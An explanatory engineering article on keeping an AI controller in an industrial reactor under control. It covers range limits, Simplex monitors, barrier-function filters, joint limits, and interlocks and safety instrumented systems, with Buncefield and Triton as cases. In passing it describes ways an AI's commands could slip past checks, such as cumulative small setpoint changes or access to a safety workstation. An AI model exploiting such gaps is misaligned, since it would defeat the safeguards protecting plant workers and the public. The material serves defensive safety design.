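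A range limit also makes an AI's errors easier to analyse. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's mistake as a disturbance to the conventional control loop below it. If the mistake has a maximum size, and the loop can absorb disturbances of that size, the plant stays near its intended state. A feed range of 95 to 105 units sets that maximum at 10 units, since no value in the range can be further than that from the best one. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and regard the general lack of formal stability proofs as the field's main open problem.

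### The three patterns in TR 5469

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers three ways to arrange a system around an AI component that may be wrong. Egawa and Mariani described them in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022), while the report was still a draft.

One pattern is a fallback mode, in which a backup built without AI takes over when a detector finds an unsafe condition. The backup may perform worse than the AI, and it may do nothing if that is safe. For the reactor, the backup could hold the feed constant at 100 units.

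Another pattern adds a supervisor that confines the AI to a safe set of actions. Designers can fix that set in advance, as with the 5 percent range, or have software calculate it while the plant runs.

The remaining pattern uses several AI models and a voter. It is meant for tasks where designers know neither a safe backup nor safe limits. If three models propose 103, 104 and 130 units, the voter might choose the middle value, 104. Suppose each model is badly wrong once in 100 proposals. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about three times in 10,000. If a tenth of the errors are common to all three, that figure rises to about 12 in 10,000, which is four times as high but still far below the 100 in 10,000 of a single model. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make shared errors less likely, such as using separate teams, different training data, different sensors and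 different kinds of AI. Voting is a poor choice for the reactor's feed rate, because engineers can work out safe limits for it. It makes more sense for a task such as recognising a person in a camera image, where nobody can write down the limits.

### Could a simpler controller still recover?

A fixed limit gives the same result for 104 units at 2,700 kPa as at 2,980 kPa. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a more flexible approach, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

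*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates software checks with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not alter its contents, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

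Checking a control command is harder, because often nobody can say whether a feed rate of 104 is the right one. Sha's solution is to check something else, namely whether the plant would still be in a condition that a simple, verified controller could handle. If it would, the command goes through, even though it may be a poor one. In the reactor, this works as follows:

1. A monitor reads the pressure, its rate of rise and the feed rate that the AI proposes.
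2. It predicts the pressure and the rate of rise one step ahead, assuming the proposal goes through.
3. It checks whether the backup controller, which cuts the feed to 80 units, could keep the pressure below 3,000 kPa from there.
4. If so, the AI's proposal reaches the plant. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose the pressure keeps rising at the same rate for five minutes after the backup cuts the feed, then levels off. The backup can succeed only if the current pressure plus five times its rise per minute is below 3,000 kPa. Starting from 2,900 kPa, the pressure would peak at 2,950 if it were rising by 10 kPa a minute, but at 3,050 if it were rising by 30. In the second case, the plant would trip even though its pressure is still within limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could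 stop in time.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the name runtime assurance for this family of methods, in which software checks commands during operation and changes the unsafe ones. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, but not the AI. They don't need to repeat that work when someone retrains the model, which removes one of the main difficulties with testing the AI itself. Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time. A validator that runs on a computer where the AI can edit files does not meet these requirements.

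The approach has worked in aviation. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, and according to Sha, the aircraft stays within the range that the simpler controller can handle. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts collisions with the ground and takes over from the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The system rolled it level and pulled it up. The software would have worked the same way if the unverified controller had been an AI instead of a person.

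The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said in a study that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Operators could also switch off a validator that keeps interrupting production.

Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the pressure is safe, it may propose 130 units again, and the feed will swing between 130 and 80. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator reset.

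### Simulating a command before accepting it

A monitor must determine which conditions the backup can handle. For a simple system, engineers can calculate the full set in advance. For a complex one, Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that simulates each command the AI proposes for one step and then simulates the backup taking over. The filter accepts the command only if the whole simulated path stays within limits and ends in a condition that engineers already know to be safe.

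Researchers who connect language models to plants usually simulate the effect of a proposed command over a longer period in a digital twin, a simulation of the plant that starts from its current condition. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with checking written rules, which takes little computation and gives the same answer every time but does not show how the process will respond. A temperature setpoint may satisfy every rule even though the cooling is already at full power and cannot reach it. A digital twin would show the temperature stopping short of the setpoint. For slow changes, the tutorial adds continuous monitoring, because the plant may depart from the simulated path after the command has passed the check.

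The validator also needs a procedure for rejected proposals. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), rule-based code examines the simulation's results and sends back specific reasons for a rejection, such as a valve that would have to move too fast, so that the AI can revise its plan. If the AI finds no safe plan within a set time, control passes to the safety system. Without a time limit, the AI could keep revising its plan while the pressure rises.

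Some validators check more than physical limits. One design compared in *OperAItor* checks whether the action is supported by evidence, within the agent's authority and consistent with operating procedures. An added simulation can then project the consequences. Google's data-centre cooling AI has two layers of checks, one of them in the local control system.

### A barrier that tightens near the limit

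A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from the AI to the backup. A control barrier function instead reduces the AI's freedom gradually as the plant approaches a limit. The method starts with a quantity *h* that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For the reactor, *h* is the remaining margin:

*h* = 3,000 − pressure

A theorem by the mathematician Nagumo from the 1940s implies that the plant never leaves the safe region if *h* is not falling whenever it reaches zero. On its own this is little help to an engineer, because it allows the pressure to race towards 3,000 kPa as long as it stops there instantly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition that applies throughout the safe region. In its simplest form it is:

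rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* × *h*

Here *a* is a positive coefficient that the designer chooses. For the reactor, with *a* = 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes:

rate of pressure rise ≤ 0.1 × (3,000 − pressure)

| Pressure (kPa) | Remaining margin (kPa) | Fastest permitted rise (kPa a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 300 | 30 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 10 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI always pushes the pressure up as fast as the condition allows, the margin shrinks from 300 kPa to about 110 after 10 minutes and 15 after half an hour. In theory it never reaches zero. If noise or a modelling error carries the pressure past the limit, *h* becomes negative and the same formula requires the pressure to fall. (A real reactor would already have tripped, so its designer would put the barrier lower, perhaps at 2,950 kPa.)

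The filter passes on the permitted command closest to the AI's proposal. To find it, the filter needs a model of how feed affects pressure. Suppose the pressure begins to rise by 2 kPa a minute for each unit of feed above the rate that holds it steady. At 2,900 kPa, the steady rate is 110 units. If the AI proposes 125 units, the filter reduces the feed to 115, because 125 would make the pressure rise by 30 kPa a minute, three times the permitted 10 kPa a minute. With these numbers, the ceiling is 115 units at every pressure, the same as the widest safe range limit.

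On the day of weak cooling, each unit has twice the effect, so the filter lowers its ceiling to 107.5 units and trims a proposal of 108 that would have tripped the plant. A fixed limit would have to stay at or below 107.5 all year to be safe on both days. On normal days, the filter gives the AI twice as much room as that limit would, provided the filter's model includes the state of the cooling.

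The designer has to match the coefficient to the equipment. If a cut in feed takes five minutes to work, a coefficient of 0.1 limits the pressure rise during that delay to half the remaining margin. With a coefficient of 0.3, pressure at 2,900 kPa could rise by 30 kPa a minute, or 150 kPa before the cut took effect, which would trip the reactor.

Even a filter that works correctly can lead the plant into a state nobody intended. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters can create unwanted resting points, endless cycles and paths that drift away without limit. If the reactor's AI proposes 125 units all day and the filter reduces each proposal to 115, the pressure rises slowly towards the limit and stays there, where any small disturbance could trip the plant.

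### What gets past the checks

If a pressure sensor sticks at 2,700 kPa while the real pressure is 2,950 kPa, the barrier condition still permits a rise of 30 kPa a minute, which would use up the remaining 50 kPa of margin in less than two minutes. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that readings are plausible and that each component is still sending signals, but the stuck reading would pass the plausibility check because 2,700 kPa is the most plausible value for this reactor. Comparing it with a second sensor would reveal the fault. The 5 percent range limit does not use the pressure reading, so it still holds the AI to a rise of 100 kPa. A simple clamp is therefore worth keeping even alongside a more sophisticated filter.

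An outdated process model causes a similar problem. Suppose deposits have built up in the cooling system, so each unit of feed adds 40 kPa, but the digital twin still uses 20. When the AI proposes 108 units, the validator accepts because the twin predicts 2,860 kPa, but the real pressure rises towards 3,020. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that Simplex itself can fail in this way, because physical damage can change the plant's behaviour and invalidate the stored model. Their version adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model and switches to a robust backup when the difference is too large. In the reactor, a monitor with a threshold of 50 kPa would switch to the backup when the twin predicted 2,750 kPa and the gauge read 2,800. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the sensors and actuators work and that the engineers know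 how large the departure can become.

Experiments can hide this weakness. *OperAItor* tested its digital-twin validator with a model that matched the simulated plant exactly. That is a reasonable way to compare validators, but a real plant's twin will never be that accurate.

A slow AI adds to the problem. Du and Chan liken a language model's response time to a delay in a control network. If a reactor's pressure rises by 20 kPa a minute and the model takes a minute to respond, its proposal is based on a pressure 20 kPa below the current one. The validator should therefore check the proposal against the latest readings, not the ones the model received.

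Harm can also occur within the limits. A feed of 105 units may be safe for the reactor but leave too much raw material unreacted and spoil the product. An AI that moves the feed between 99 and 101 every 10 minutes stays well inside a 5 percent range, but it moves the valve more than 52,000 times a year. The pressure checks would detect neither problem, so designers have to add limits for quality and wear. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes such a limit on control quality for machines that process material between rollers. Its filter rejects a change that meets every safety limit but makes the simulated machine perform worse than before.

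A validator can also be too strict. A rule written for normal operation may block an unusual action that the AI proposes and that would rescue the plant. The last accepted setting then stays in force, even though it may be causing the problem.

### Changes that are dangerous only together

Suppose a validator allows any single change that adds no more than 120 kPa of pressure. The AI raises the feed, which adds 100 kPa. It then raises the reactor's temperature setpoint, which adds 110 kPa, and reduces the flow of gas out of the reactor, which adds another 110 kPa. Each change passes, but together they add 320 kPa, which exceeds the plant's margin of 300 kPa, and the reactor trips.

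A validator that checks the current pressure might catch the third change. Once the first two have taken effect, the pressure is 2,910 kPa, and another 110 kPa would clearly be too much. But if the AI makes all three changes within a few minutes, the gauge may still read close to 2,700 kPa when the third is proposed. The validator then has to include the effects of changes it has already accepted but that don't yet show in the reading. The same problem can occur when three AI agents each control one setpoint and none has access to the others' changes.

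*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case in a mobile phone network, where an agent gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its local check, but the public safety service eventually misses its recovery deadline. The paper argues that checks on individual actions cannot rule out this kind of failure, and that future systems must verify the whole sequence of actions and its effects.

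The simplest remedy for the reactor is a joint limit. The validator adds up the predicted effects of all three setpoints, including pending changes, and rejects any proposal that would bring the total above, say, 270 kPa. It would accept the first two changes, which total 210 kPa, and reject the third. A fuller check simulates the proposal together with every pending change, then compares the plant's behavior with the prediction as the changes take effect. The check should measure the total from the normal operating point rather than the last accepted setting, because otherwise the AI could exceed the limit through small changes spread over hours or days.

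These checks take much more modelling than a range limit. The effects of two changes may not just add together, since a higher temperature can make extra feed react faster and raise the pressure by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The number of pairs that could interact also grows quickly, from three with three setpoints to 190 with 20. *OperAItor* needed a model with 113 variables for a small, hypothetical plant. Hobbs and colleagues note that calculating a safe region in advance becomes impractical for systems this complex, and that the regions engineers can calculate may be much smaller than the true one. Simulation avoids that calculation, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

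Separate checks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. If a separate monitor handles each danger, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Engineers can keep the checks separate by dividing the margin in advance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others keep their own guarantees. In the reactor, each of the three setpoints might get a fixed allowance of 90 kPa. If their effects are additive, the total cannot exceed 270 kPa, and no validator has to monitor the other setpoints. However, fixed allowances reduce production, because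 feed could rise by only 4.5 percent even when the other two setpoints stay unchanged, while a joint limit would then let it rise by 13.5 percent.

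## What do interlocks and safety instrumented systems guarantee?

If a bad feed rate gets past every check on the AI's commands, the interlock still shuts off the feed at 3,000 kPa, as it would after a pump failure or an operator's mistake. This gives the plant's owner something close to a guarantee. If the interlock breaks once in 100 years on average, overpressure accidents will happen less often than that, however often the AI errs. This holds only if the interlock covers the hazard and its failures are independent of whatever raises the pressure.

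### From the pressure switch to the feed valve

The simplest interlock contains no software. In the reactor, engineers could wire a pressure switch to a small electric valve that supplies compressed air to the feed valve. Below 3,000 kPa the switch stays closed, current flows, and the air holds the feed valve open against a spring. At 3,000 kPa the switch opens, the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the feed valve. A cut wire or a loss of air pressure also closes it, so these faults shut the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected. An AI cannot override this interlock with a command, because nothing in the circuit receives commands.

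HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for sites with major hazards, uses the word "interlock" more narrowly, for a device that blocks a dangerous action, such as opening the feed valve while the cooling pump is off. The interlock releases by itself when the condition clears. A trip shuts the process down after it has left its safe limits, and normally stays in force until someone resets it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety* (2016), the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants usually called IEC 61511, has the same reset rule. Like the latch on a backup controller, this rule prevents repeated swings, provided the AI has no access to the reset.

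A safety instrumented system (SIS) does the same job with more parts. The reactor's SIS might have three pressure transmitters, a logic solver (a computer built for safety duties) and two shutoff valves in the feed pipe. A transmitter sends a continuous reading, so staff can see if it drifts or freezes, whereas a switch gives no sign of a fault until the pressure reaches its limit. When two of the three readings exceed 3,000 kPa, the logic solver trips the reactor by cutting the power that keeps the shutoff valves open. Because two readings are needed, one faulty transmitter can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. IEC also normally requires a manual shutdown, such as an emergency button, that does not depend on the logic solver.

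HSE warns that actuators are often the most unreliable part of a trip. A shutoff valve that has stood open for a year may stick when it has to close. Plants can partly close such a valve during normal operation to check whether it still moves, but this doesn't prove that it will shut tightly.

The rules already keep AI out of some safety logic. Before a plant can use a general-purpose controller with a good track record in a medium-integrity safety function, IEC requires an assessment showing, among other things, that the controller uses no AI. A separate international standard on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC 22440, was still in progress in May 2026. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, points out that AI in manufacturing still has to meet the existing safety standards.

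### Why the SIS is separate from normal control

The IEC requires the SIS to be separate and independent enough from the normal control system to preserve the SIS's integrity, unless the normal control system itself meets the safety standard. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives five reasons for separation. It reduces the effect of control failures on the SIS, lets engineers change the control system freely, makes the SIS easier to assess, makes access easier to restrict, and reduces the analysis needed.

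These reasons are stronger for a control system that contains AI. An owner may want to retrain the model every month without recertifying the pressure trip each time. If the AI ran on the same controller as the trip, any part of the AI that could interfere with the trip would count as part of the SIS under IEC's rules. Engineers would then have to show that the AI met the safety standard, which separation is meant to make unnecessary.

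The Association describes four arrangements. The table adds what each would mean for an AI in the normal control system.

| Arrangement | What control and SIS share | Consequence for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No networks, controllers or engineering workstations | The AI has no electronic route to the SIS |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | The AI can receive SIS readings, and the link must not let it affect the trip |
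| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | Access controls have to keep the AI away from the safety program |
| Common | The logic solver itself | Protection depends on separation inside one controller |

In 2017, the Association found that "integrated" systems were increasingly prevalent and "common" systems were still rare. It also warned that the same team may engineer and maintain both the control system and the safety system when they come from one supplier. That team could then build the same misunderstanding of the reactor into the control program and the trip logic, even if the two run on separate machines.

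### Integrity levels and proof tests

IEC sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs) by their probability of failure on demand (PFD). The right-hand column shows what each level would achieve if the function were needed once in ten years.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 1,000 years |
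| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

SIL 4 also exists, but the IEC tells designers who need to reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000 to reconsider the process first, for example by storing less of the hazardous material.

An interlock can fail without anyone noticing. If the pressure switch seizes in its closed position, the reactor runs normally until the day the pressure rises. Staff look for such faults in a proof test, in which they check every part from the sensor to the valve. For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one piece of logic and one valve, the formula is:

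PFD = (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can begin at any time between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval before someone finds it. Suppose the reactor's interlock fails dangerously 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years, and staff test it every year. Its PFD is 0.005, within the SIL 2 band. Testing ten times a year would lower the PFD to 0.0005, but the interlock would still not normally qualify for SIL 3, because IEC also requires a SIL 3 function to survive a single hardware fault.

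The failure rate has to come from similar devices in similar conditions, and IEC asks for an upper bound with at least 70 percent confidence. About 120 device-years without a dangerous failure would support a rate of 0.01 dangerous failures per device per year at that confidence. An industry that uses thousands of identical transmitters can collect this data quickly, but nobody can do so for an AI model that changes every few months.

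### When redundant channels fail together

Suppose designers give the reactor two complete channels, either of which can shut off the feed. If they fail independently and staff test both on the same day each year, the pair's PFD is about 0.000033, or 150 times better than one channel. (Multiplying 0.005 by 0.005 gives 0.000025, which is slightly too optimistic, because both channels are most likely to have failed just before a test.)

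If a tenth of the failures have a common cause and disable both channels at once, these shared failures alone contribute 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, so the total PFD is about 0.00053. The second channel then reduces the PFD by a factor of about nine instead of 150. Three channels, two of which must agree, would have almost the same PFD, about 0.00058. Once shared failures dominate, adding more identical equipment does little to reduce the PFD.

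In guidance on the standard's first edition, IEC (2003) lists blocked instrument connections, corrosion, harsh surroundings, software errors, power supplies and human error as common causes. Using different makes of transmitter protects against a shared design fault. But if both makes connect to the reactor through the same type of fitting, the fittings may still clog in the same way, and unfamiliar equipment can lead to more maintenance mistakes. A technician could also miscalibrate every transmitter on the same morning. Testing the channels at different times of year makes that less likely and shortens the period in which both are overdue for testing.

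### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis combines the PFD of the SIS with those of the other safeguards. Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, the SIS has a PFD of 0.005, and a spring-loaded relief valve, which vents the reactor if the pressure goes too high, fails one time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 accidents a year

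That is one accident in two million years. If the AI also sends the reactor ten dangerous feed rates a year that pass the validator, and the same safeguards apply, the calculation starts with 10 instead of 0.1. The result is 0.00005 accidents a year, or one in 20,000 years. An owner whose target is one in 100,000 years would no longer meet it after installing the AI.

IEC limits how much protection designers may claim from the normal control system. Unless that system meets the safety standard, they may claim that each layer in it reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. If a failure of the control system started the event, only one such layer counts. For example, if the AI, its validator and the operator's alarm all run in the normal control system and the AI causes the event, the designer may claim the validator or the alarm, but not both, and must show that the chosen layer is independent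 of the AI. A backup controller that mirrors the main one does not count as a second layer, because the two share components and software.

The AI's own error rate is the hardest number to supply. The standard's first edition, IEC (2003), did not let designers assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a conventional control system. This limits how reliable designers may assume such a system is, and does not mean that an AI is as reliable. HSE treats direct control of a process by a learning system as novel and expects an adequate assessment of its risks. Without a reliable error rate for the AI, designers can instead work out the highest accident frequency that any error rate could produce.

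### What happens as the AI errs more often?

Let *D* be the demand rate, the number of times a year that the process calls on the interlock. Let *L* be the interlock's rate of dangerous undetected failures and *T* the time between proof tests. Suppose the interlock fails when a time *s* remains until the next test. An accident follows if at least one demand arrives before that test, which has a probability of 1 − exp(−*D* × *s*). The failure can occur at any point in the interval, so *s* can be anything from zero to *T*. Averaging over those values and multiplying by the failure rate gives:

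accident frequency ≈ *L* × [1 − (1 − exp(−*DT*)) ÷ (*DT*)]

For the reactor, *L* is 0.01 a year and *T* is one year. The table compares this formula's results with the demand rate multiplied by the PFD of 0.005.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year | Demand rate × PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 52 | 0.0098 | 0.26 |

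When demands are rare, staff usually find a broken interlock before a demand occurs, and ten times as many demands cause ten times as many accidents. When demands are frequent, one almost always occurs between the interlock's failure and the next test, so nearly every failure leads to an accident. The AI's errors do not make the interlock break more often, so the accident frequency approaches *L*, or one in 100 years, but never exceeds it. The simple multiplication overstates the risk because it counts repeated accidents from the same broken interlock, which staff would repair after the first.

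This ceiling is useful because it doesn't depend on the AI's unknown error rate, but it may still be too high. An accident every 100 years is unacceptable for a reactor that could kill people, and adding a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 would lower the ceiling only to one every 10,000 years. Without the valve, an interlock with two channels that share a tenth of their failures would lower it to about one every 1,000 years.

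More frequent testing hardly helps at high demand rates. With one demand a week, testing every three months instead of every year reduces the accident frequency only from 0.0098 to 0.0092 a year. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as demands occur, which for weekly demands would mean a test every 17 hours. When demands exceed one a year, HSE also replaces PFD with the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure rate of 0.01 a year is about 0.0000011 an hour, which IEC places in SIL 1. The same interlock therefore drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 only because the AI calls on it more often.

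The calculation assumes that demands arrive at random, that each test finds every fault, that staff repair faults at once, and that a working interlock always acts in time. It also assumes that use does not wear out the interlock. If the feed valve sticks once in every 1,000 closures, regardless of its age, weekly demands add 0.052 accidents a year, more than five times the supposed ceiling. An owner can't rely on the ceiling without evidence that the valve tolerates frequent trips. Each trip also stops production and may create new hazards.

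The owner can at least find out when the AI makes more demands than the designers planned for. IEC requires the safety specification to state the assumed demand rate, and staff to monitor the actual rate and investigate differences. Suppose the designers assumed one demand in ten years and the reactor trips three times in the AI's first year. If their assumption were still correct, the chance of three or more trips in a year would be about one in 6,000. The owner should then restrict the AI until someone has found the cause, even if every trip worked.

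### Hazards that the interlock does not cover

Egawa and Mariani cite the standard definition of a safety function, which refers to a specific hazardous event. The reactor's pressure trip protects against overpressure but not against a toxic by-product that forms at normal pressure. The calculation above does not cover that hazard either.

Engineers identify hazards by going through the plant piece by piece and asking what would happen if, for example, the flow were too high or the cooling too low. They usually don't consider two unrelated deviations happening at the same time, which is often reasonable for conventional plants. Suppose high feed and low cooling each occur once in ten years and last a day. By chance, they would overlap about once in 18,000 years. But an AI that sets both the feed and the cooling can cause both deviations with one mistake. If it makes that mistake once a year,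 they will occur together about 18,000 times as often as they would by chance.

The pressure trip still responds when high feed and low cooling occur together, but it may respond too late. Suppose the trip point is 3,000 kPa, the reactor can withstand 3,300 kPa, and the pressure keeps rising for two minutes after it reaches the trip point, while the valves close and the reaction slows. If the pressure rises by 10 kPa a minute, it peaks at 3,020 kPa, and if it rises by 100 kPa a minute, it peaks at 3,200 kPa. If the combination raises it by 200 kPa a minute, it reaches 3,400 kPa even though every part of the SIS works. The relief valve may also be too small if its designers considered only one deviation at a time.

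In other cases, the danger builds while the pressure stays normal. If the AI lowers the temperature while raising the feed, raw material can enter the reactor faster than it reacts and build up. When the AI later raises the temperature, all the unreacted material may react at once, even though every setpoint has stayed within its permitted range. For reactions that release heat, HSE expects designers to show that the protection can handle the worst mixtures and most extreme conditions.

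Trips that are each correct can be dangerous when they happen together. The IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur at once. Its example is several units venting to the same flare, which burns off waste gas. An AI that controls three reactors could trip all three within a minute and send the flare more gas than it can burn.

The hazard study should therefore treat the AI as a single cause that can move all its setpoints at once to any permitted values. If each setpoint can be low, normal or high, three setpoints give 26 abnormal combinations and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Limiting how many setpoints the AI controls makes the study feasible, and a joint limit on their combined effect removes many of the dangerous combinations.

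Mistakes in specifying what a control or safety system must do have also caused many past incidents. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers 34 incidents in which control systems failed. According to FMLink's summary of the book, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 percent of them. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for another 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent.

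HSE compiled these incidents for a 1995 edition and chose them for their lessons, so the percentages are at best a rough guide. The incidents still include failures that the PFD formula omits, because it counts only random hardware failures. If someone specifies a trip at 3,300 kPa when the reactor needs one at 3,000 kPa, the trip can pass every proof test and still not protect it. Connecting an AI is a change after commissioning. IEC notes that owners can review changes to normal control for their effect on the nature or frequency of demands on the SIS.

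### Buncefield, 2005

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3:05 the gauge that sent the tank's level reading to the control room stuck. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all three used that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the inlet valves when the tank was nearly full, but it didn't work. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

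*Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (Britain's regulators for major hazards), explains how a missing padlock disabled the switch. The switch worked only when its test lever was horizontal. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering it disabled the switch and served no purpose on this tank. The padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place, but the manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After tests, the lever was either down or free to fall.

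The PFD formula assumes that a proof test restores the interlock to working order, but at Buncefield the test itself could disable the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal, so the switch no longer depended on anyone knowing what the padlock was for.

The demand rate was also much higher than it should have been. The gauge had stuck 14 times in about 100 days, a rate of about 50 a year. Each time it stuck during filling, the depot needed an alert supervisor or a working switch to prevent an overflow. Staff often freed the gauge and carried on, and the operations manager did not know how often it was failing. The Competent Authority observed that the unreliable gauge and the inoperable switch each made the depot more dependent on the other. An AI that often needs correcting could similarly make a plant more dependent on its SIS if operators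 treat each correction as routine and assume the SIS will catch whatever they miss.

The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button that was meant to close all the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were supposed to protect the plant if everything else failed. The intruders tried to install malware on them, which investigators named Triton. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation of the shutdown exposed the intrusion.

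The PFD formulas do not apply to an attack like this because they treat a failed interlock and a dangerous pressure rise as separate events that rarely coincide. An intruder who controls both the control and safety systems can disable the interlock and then raise the pressure. Two SIS channels with the same software give little extra protection if the intruder can change both. The 61508 Association warns that cybersecurity risks grow as control and safety systems become more integrated, and regards a shared engineering workstation as a particular challenge. An AI agent with access to that workstation would raise the same concern, even without hostile intent.

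### Bypasses, late tests and shared sensors

Staff sometimes have to bypass an interlock to test or repair it while the plant runs. One day of bypass a year adds 1/365, or about 0.0027, to the reactor interlock's PFD of 0.005. A week adds 0.019 and lowers the interlock from SIL 2 to SIL 1. At Buncefield, staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use and did not get a new one until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a working switch. Nine months without protection in a year gives an average PFD of at least 0.75.

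The ceiling on accidents also no longer holds during a bypass. If the AI makes one dangerous error a week, the chance of at least one during a one-day bypass is about 13 percent. One such bypass a year adds 0.13 accidents a year, 13 times the ceiling of 0.01. If a demand occurred only once in ten years, the same bypass would add 0.0003. IEC requires a maximum time for each bypass, a log, authorisation, and a hazard analysis showing that other measures provide enough protection in the meantime. For the reactor, one such measure would be automatically freezing the AI's setpoints whenever someone bypasses the pressure trip.

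Late tests matter most when demands are rare. If staff test the interlock after three years instead of one, its PFD triples to 0.015 and it falls to SIL 1. IEC requires managers to review postponed tests and prevent significant delays, but lets them decide what counts as significant.

Sharing a sensor between normal control and the SIS can remove the SIS's protection entirely. IEC gives the example of a tank in which one level sensor serves both. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller opens the inlet valve and the SIS does not detect the overflow. If the sensor sticks this way once in 50 years and there are no other safeguards, the tank overflows once in 50 years, compared with once in 10,000 years if a separate SIS has a PFD of 0.005. In IEC's view, a single shared sensor rarely provides enough protection even for SIL 1.

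The AI can still use readings from the SIS if they travel in one direction, through equipment that stops a fault on the control side from reaching the safety side. Comparing the SIS transmitters with the ordinary pressure gauge could reveal a frozen transmitter months before the next proof test. IEC also suggests that normal control can use the middle of three SIS readings, so that a single stuck transmitter does not disrupt it. But if all three transmitters connect to the reactor through one pipe and that pipe clogs, the AI may keep raising the feed while the SIS still reads 2,700 kPa.

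## What if shutting down is itself dangerous?

When the reactor trips, the feed valve closes and the pressure falls. This works because the reactor is safe without fresh material. Other processes have no safe state, or can reach one only by passing through another hazard. Alhazmi contrasts chemical plants with driverless metros, which can run unattended because a train in trouble can stop safely.

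| Process | What a sudden stop does | Hazard that remains or appears |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless train | Halts the train | Little, if passengers can get out |
| Chemical reactor | Cuts off the raw material | Material left inside, and the restart |
| Power grid | Disconnects a line or a power station | Other lines and stations must take over its share at once |
| Long liquid pipeline | Stops a moving column of liquid | A pressure surge |
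| Waterworks | Ends the supply | Dirty water can seep into pipes that have lost pressure |

### How protective trips spread a blackout

Disconnecting a power line protects it from damage, but customers go on drawing the same power, which then flows through the remaining lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects too, the others have to carry even more. This happened in North America on 14 August 2003, and a related process brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025, though AI caused neither blackout.

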